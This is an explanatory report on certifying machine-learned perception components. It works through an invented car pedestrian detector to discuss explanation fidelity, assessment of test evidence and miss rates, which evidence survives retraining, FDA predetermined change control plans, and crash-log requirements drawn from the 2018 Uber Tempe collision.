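Ward and Habli distinguish an explanation's fidelity from whether it satisfies its audience. They warn that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead, because they may not capture causes, several quite different explanations may fit equally well, and a small change to the input may produce a different one.

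Their worked example is DeepMind's system for eye disease, in which one network produces a map of the retina and another makes the diagnosis. They consider the map faithful by definition because it is part of the system. This is true in an important respect, because the diagnosing network receives only the map and its answer has to depend on it. If a single network produced both the map and the diagnosis, a correct map would prove much less. But clinicians still can't see why the first network labelled a patch of tissue as fluid, or how the diagnosing network weighed that label.

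The template has no thresholds, and Ward and Habli left testing it with practitioners to later work. Its main value is that a developer has to say who will use an explanation and what for. Elsewhere, in *Interpretability requirements*, Ward notes that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards, while another, in which no accident is acceptable, may need to predict what the model will do.

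### Whether a standard should require explanations at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that people can understand directly, rather than opaque models with separate explanations. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age and criminal record, that predicts reoffending about as well as a secret commercial score used in American courts.

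Rudin's argument is strong where a model has a few meaningful inputs, as a sepsis model might. The detector's inputs are pixels, and readable detectors have usually been less accurate. Suppose a readable one misses 90 of every 1,000 people on unlit streets, while the network misses 40 (invented figures). Requiring the readable detector would mean missing 50 more people per 1,000. Rudin's proposed rule wouldn't require this, because it bans an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule, which would suit a safety standard: anyone who sells an opaque model must report how well a readable alternative performs. The carmaker would then have to build and test a readable detector before claiming that it needs the network.

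The philosopher Alex John London would require proof of performance instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still can't fully explain lithium. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They doubt that current explanation methods can justify a decision about an individual patient. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there. They recommend thorough validation and advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use, though they accept that explanations help developers look for faults.

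Tests of heat maps largely support the critics who would rely on performance testing instead of explanations, since a map's apparent fidelity can depend on the colour of the patches used to cover parts of the image. Their comparison with aspirin, which doctors used before anyone knew how it worked, is weaker. Aspirin has the same composition in every trial, whereas a retrained detector is in effect a new drug. Performance figures also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test. The carmaker tested its detector thoroughly but didn't look at bus shelters until the detector missed people there. An explanation that drew attention to the posters in the shelters would have been useful even without proof of its fidelity, because the carmaker could have checked the suspicion with new images.

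Other researchers want explanations for particular purposes. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more hopeful and see explanations as a basis for certification. They also warn that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding, and want developers to validate explanations as rigorously as models. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition says it is currently impractical to require a sufficient explanation of every decision from systems like the detector, but recommends using explanations to analyse incidents if the input was recorded.

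This last position fits the evidence best, but naming a purpose isn't enough. Incident analysis is the purpose people mention most often, yet the NVIDIA researchers did no better than guessing when they tried it. A standard that requires an explanation for a task should also require proof that the method can do that task.

### A test with known causes

The NVIDIA experiment suggests how to obtain this proof. If testers cause the failures themselves, they know the right answers. A clause for the imaginary car could read (all figures are invented):

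> A developer may rely on an explanation method to identify the cause of a missed pedestrian only if the method has passed the following test on the same model version. An independent laboratory shall take encounters in which the detector marked the person and make one change to each that causes a miss. It shall use six kinds of change and produce 50 misses with each. An analyst who doesn't know which change the laboratory made shall use the method to name it, and shall be correct for at least 80 per cent of the misses of each kind. A second analyst shall try to name the changes from the images alone. The laboratory shall report both analysts' results.

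The second analyst, who works without the explanation, is needed because some changes, such as darkening, are obvious from the picture alone. If both analysts are right 85 per cent of the time, the explanation has added nothing. Random guessing among six equally common changes would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

The test is easier than the task in practice. Real misses often have combined causes, like the dark coat and the unlit road, so the laboratory should include some pairs of changes that cause a miss only together. The laboratory also can't include causes that nobody has thought of. A method that passes could still give a wrong answer after a crash, so an investigator should confirm its answer with new encounters wherever possible.

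A developer can keep using a method that fails the test. A heat map could still lead the carmaker to suspect that posters confuse the detector. The evidence would then come from running the comparison in the developers' clause with and without posters.

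## Assessing a submission and reassessing it after retraining

An assessor must decide whether the records, tests and explanations in a submission are together sufficient. Suppose the carmaker has collected the missing images of people in dark clothing on wet roads and trained version 9 of the detector. It submits this version for roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, in all four lighting conditions. The requirement allows 1 missed pedestrian per 1,000 encounters. All results for the car are invented.

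| Slice | Encounters | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3,100 | 0 | 0.97 per 1,000 |
| Dusk | 3,050 | 0 | 0.98 per 1,000 |
| Lit night | 4,800 (plan allowed one miss) | 1 | 0.99 per 1,000 |
| Unlit night | 1,200 | 0 | 2.5 per 1,000 |

### Working through the file

The assessor first confirms the scope and the version. She reads the parameter file out of a production car, computes its hash and compares it with the hash on every test report. The detection threshold has to match too. She finds that the dusk report covers the model as it was before engineers converted it for the car's processor, so the carmaker repeats that test on the converted file and gets the same result.

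Next, she follows a sample of traces in both directions. She may find a hazard that leads to a requirement without evidence, or a batch of images that traces back to no requirement. Version 9's training set contains 6,000 images of people on electric scooters, which an engineer added after reading about an accident. The images may well help, but they have also changed the parameters that the detector uses for everybody else, and the hazard analysis still doesn't mention scooters.

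The certifier's clause specifies 40 links chosen at random. If one link in 20 is faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. If only one in 100 is faulty, the chance is 33 per cent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness, but the sample could easily miss a single faulty link.

She then reruns some of the tests. On 300 stored encounters, the detector should reproduce the reported marks almost exactly, and any larger difference suggests the wrong file or undocumented image processing. This checks only that the records match the detector, so a laboratory also stages 100 new encounters on unlit streets that the carmaker has never used. These are too few to confirm a limit of 1 miss in 1,000, but a detector with a true miss rate of 40 in 1,000, like version 7's, would have a 98 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 100 people.

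For each explanation, the assessor writes down the question in the clause and checks whether this type of explanation could answer it. The detector's single miss on lit streets was a woman under a dark umbrella. The question in the developers' clause is what triggered the miss, and the carmaker has sent a heat map that highlights the umbrella. The map can't establish a trigger, so the assessor requests the comparison specified in the clause. In that comparison, the detector misses 11 of 200 people under dark umbrellas at night on lit streets and none of 200 people without them. The carmaker finds no such weakness by day or at dusk.

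The test also lacked a separate slice for dark umbrellas. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 recommends checking whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of each risky situation. Only 18 of the 4,800 encounters on lit streets involved a dark umbrella, because the laboratory worked mostly on dry nights. If 5 per cent of the people whom drivers meet on these streets over a year carry one, umbrellas alone would cause 0.05 × 0.055 = 0.00275 misses per encounter, or 2.75 per 1,000. That is nearly three times the limit, although the lit-street slice passed its test. An assessor can find such gaps by comparing the test with sources that the developer didn't choose, such as weather records and accident statistics.

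Finally, she lists what remains unknown, which claims depend on it and what evidence would settle it. For version 9, the list includes the photographs that another company first trained the network on.

### The verdict on version 9

On unlit streets, the detector missed nobody in 1,200 encounters. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 per cent, the highest the requirement allows, would have a 30 per cent chance of the same result. The test supports a miss rate of at most 0.25 per cent, so it does not show that the detector meets the requirement.

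If the only problem is too few encounters, the obvious remedy is more tests. The carmaker needs another 1,795 encounters without a miss. It may add these to the first 1,200 if the detector's parameters stay the same and a single miss counts as failure. A detector with half the permitted miss rate has a 41 per cent chance of completing the additional 1,795 without a miss.

A narrower operational design domain works if the car can recognise the excluded condition. The car has sensors for light and rain, so the carmaker could exclude unlit streets and rain after dark. The carmaker couldn't sensibly exclude people under dark umbrellas, because the car would have to detect them first. The disadvantage of a narrower domain is that drivers lose the assurance in the conditions where they can see least.

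A supervisor could meet part of the requirement. If the detector misses at most 2.5 people per 1,000, an independent radar function that catches 60 per cent of those people would reduce the misses to at most 1 per 1,000. The developer has to measure that 60 per cent on people the detector missed, but it missed no one in the test on unlit streets. The developer could use the 200 people version 7 missed instead, although version 9 may miss different people.

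Refusal is right when the assessor can't trust the evidence or when the detector fails in ways that nobody can confine to a recognisable condition, but neither is true here.

The assessor approves version 9 for day, dusk and dry nights on lit streets. In other conditions, emergency braking may stay switched on if it meets the limit on unnecessary braking, but the carmaker must warn drivers and may not claim that it works. The carmaker can remove the restriction on unlit streets with 1,795 more encounters. Removing the restriction on rain requires retraining, and none of the encounters with version 9 would count as evidence for the new version, so the carmaker should retrain before collecting more.

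### Signs of a bad submission

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test data leaked into training | Much better results on stored encounters than on new ones | Search both sets for the same places, people and dates |
| Explanations chosen for their looks | A few tidy pictures, nearly all of correct detections | Choose cases at random and have the developer explain those |
| Documents for a different model version | Hashes, thresholds or dates that don't match | Compute the hash from the file in the car |
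| Claims that cite only process | A claim about behaviour that rests on a certificate or the minutes of a meeting | Ask which result would change if the detector got worse |

Training and test images from the same streets can cause a leak even if no image appears in both sets. In medicine, the FDA wants test data from several sites that supplied no training data.

Evidence about the development process still has some value. TR 5469 recommends examining how developers built a model because tests of a learned component are not always complete. A record that two people labelled each image supports a claim about the labels, but it can't show by itself that the detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000.

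### Which evidence survives retraining

The carmaker now adds 8,000 images of people under umbrellas and trains version 10. A small change to the data may affect behaviour that seems unrelated, as happened with the posters and the bus shelters.

| Record | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Survive, unless a new hazard prompted the retraining |
| Labelling rules and records of the old images | Survive if nobody has changed them |
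| Reviews of the code, compiler and processor | Survive if these stay the same |
| Recordings of test encounters | Survive if the developer hasn't seen them or their results |
| Test results in every slice | Expire |
| Proofs, fidelity tests and confirmed triggering conditions | Expire, because each applies to one parameter file |
| The supervisor's success rate on missed people | Expires, because version 10 may miss different people |
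| The notice for drivers | Needs checking against the new results |

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case for perception components and presents an optimistic view of the work needed to reassess them after retraining. The structure of the safety argument depends on the task, so developers can keep it and only have to recompute the measured limits on the component's errors. They can then update the higher-level claims automatically. This saves a lot of writing, but those limits take more work to produce than any other part of the evidence.

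The recordings make the tests easier to repeat, since running version 10 on stored frames takes computing time instead of test drives. The laboratory can also list the encounters on which the two versions differ. Suppose that, in a set of difficult scenes, version 10 finds 15 people whom version 9 missed and misses 12 whom version 9 found. The total has improved, but if 9 of the 12 are children, the carmaker has a new problem with detecting children.

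### Tracing a change through the safety argument

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes how developers traditionally reassess a safety case by hand after a system change. They check whether the evidence still supports each claim and whether the argument reflects new requirements, and then review the argument's logic. The paper proposes software that highlights some of the affected parts. Manual work was still the norm when de la Vara and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners for *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016).

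In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to a factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking. They attach tags such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence, so that a database query finds whatever a change might affect. Where possible, they also turn assumptions into formulas that a computer can check.

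One such assumption is that false alarms are harmless because the vehicle behind keeps far enough away to stop. In an invented example, that vehicle follows 1.2 metres behind and needs 0.9 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 2 metres per second it needs 1.6 metres. If a factory raises its speed limit to 2 metres per second, the formula becomes false and the software marks the evidence as invalid.

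Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In the first, all the evidence remains valid and the developer only updates the stored values, perhaps after repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. In the second, some evidence is no longer valid, but new data or other improvements may make it valid again. In the third, people have to rewrite the argument, for example because the network now labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The software is a research prototype, and the paper reports no measurements of how many affected items it finds.

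Other methods follow existing links between the system and the argument. According to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), one works only with a particular template for machine learning components, while another relies on people to filter out false alarms.

All these methods work best for changes outside the network. A search for "poster" would have found the evidence about posters but missed the evidence about bus shelters, because the two behaviours were connected only through shared parameters and nobody had recorded that link. A simple remedy is to tag every test result with the parameter version, so that any retraining marks all of them as expired. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield and colleagues similarly accept ordinary procedures for changes to conventional components, but think changes to learned ones almost certainly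 need additional checks for unintended behaviour.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Repeating a full assessment after every retraining could discourage manufacturers from fixing known weaknesses. For medical devices, the FDA lets manufacturers have certain changes approved in advance. It issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

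A plan has three parts. The first describes a few specific changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The December 2024 edition explains the tests in detail. The manufacturer must also test properties that it didn't intend to change but may have affected, which is right because nobody can separate the behaviours. The manufacturer compares each update with both the previous version and the original. Suppose each update is allowed to lower the share of people detected at bus shelters by half a percentage point. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version, the tenth could be 5 points worse than the version the certifier approved.

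If an update fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. Breaking the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

One example in the guidance is software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The manufacturer can release such an update without a new application. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Selling the device for that purpose requires a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

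Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and do no worse than its predecessor in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

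The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but not if the provider described the change in advance in its technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be.

A clause for the imaginary car could borrow the FDA's approach (figures invented):

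> The manufacturer may release a retrained detector without a new assessment if it has only added images of conditions within the approved operational design domain. The new version shall meet the behaviour requirement in every slice, on encounters whose images and results the developer has not seen. In each comparison listed in the plan, its miss rate shall be no more than 0.5 percentage points above that of the version the certifier last assessed. If the new version fails any test, the manufacturer shall record the failure and shall not release that version.

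This clause exempts the carmaker from a review but not from any of the tests. It would not cover version 10 if the carmaker wanted to remove the restriction on rain, because removing it would extend the approved domain.

### What the log must contain after a crash

Winfield and colleagues note that the draft of IEEE 7001 describes the event recorder only in very general terms, so a safety standard has to list the contents itself. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs:

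- the camera frames and other sensor data, all timed by the same clock
- the parameter hash, detection threshold and software version
- every possible detection with its score, including those below the threshold
- the tracked positions of each object and the path the software predicted for it
- every action the controller took or held back, with the reason
- the driver's actions and the warnings on the dashboard

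A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows why the list goes beyond detections and braking commands. A test car with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs the events from the car's data.

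The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each switch, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't identify that she was crossing. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then held back any braking for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The alert for the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

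These records allowed investigators to explain most of what the ordinary software did. A log of braking commands alone would have shown that the car hadn't braked, but not that the software was programmed to wait. The investigators also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They could identify this missing requirement without understanding the classifier, but the published timeline doesn't explain why the classifier labeled the pedestrian as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

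Incident reports don't cover a gradual decline in performance, so a standard also needs to require periodic tests. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after its release, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual deterioration, which isn't a reportable event.

### Whether assessors agree and have the skills

No published study seems to have compared several assessors' verdicts on the same submission for a learned component. Lee and colleagues describe one likely cause of disagreement, which is that teams without a shared vocabulary may mean quite different things by a robustness claim. They propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a safety case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic. That would standardise the task, but assessors could still judge the same evidence differently.

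The closest evidence comes from academic reviewing. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same 882 papers independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Safety assessors may agree more often, because they can compare results with fixed limits, whereas a conference selects the best papers. The NeurIPS result is more worrying for open questions, such as whether a German camera is similar enough to a British one.

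Direct evidence on competence is just as scarce. To assess version 9, someone had to calculate a confidence limit, recognise a leaked test set and understand the hazards of braking. Few people are likely to have learned all of this in one job, so a standard could require a team with at least one specialist in functional safety and one in machine learning.

A certification body could measure assessors' agreement and skill by planting faults in a practice submission. Suppose it plants ten faults, and six assessors working alone each find six. If they overlook faults independently, any two together would miss about 16 per cent of the faults. If they all overlook the same four, a second assessor adds nothing, but the body knows which faults to train assessors to find.
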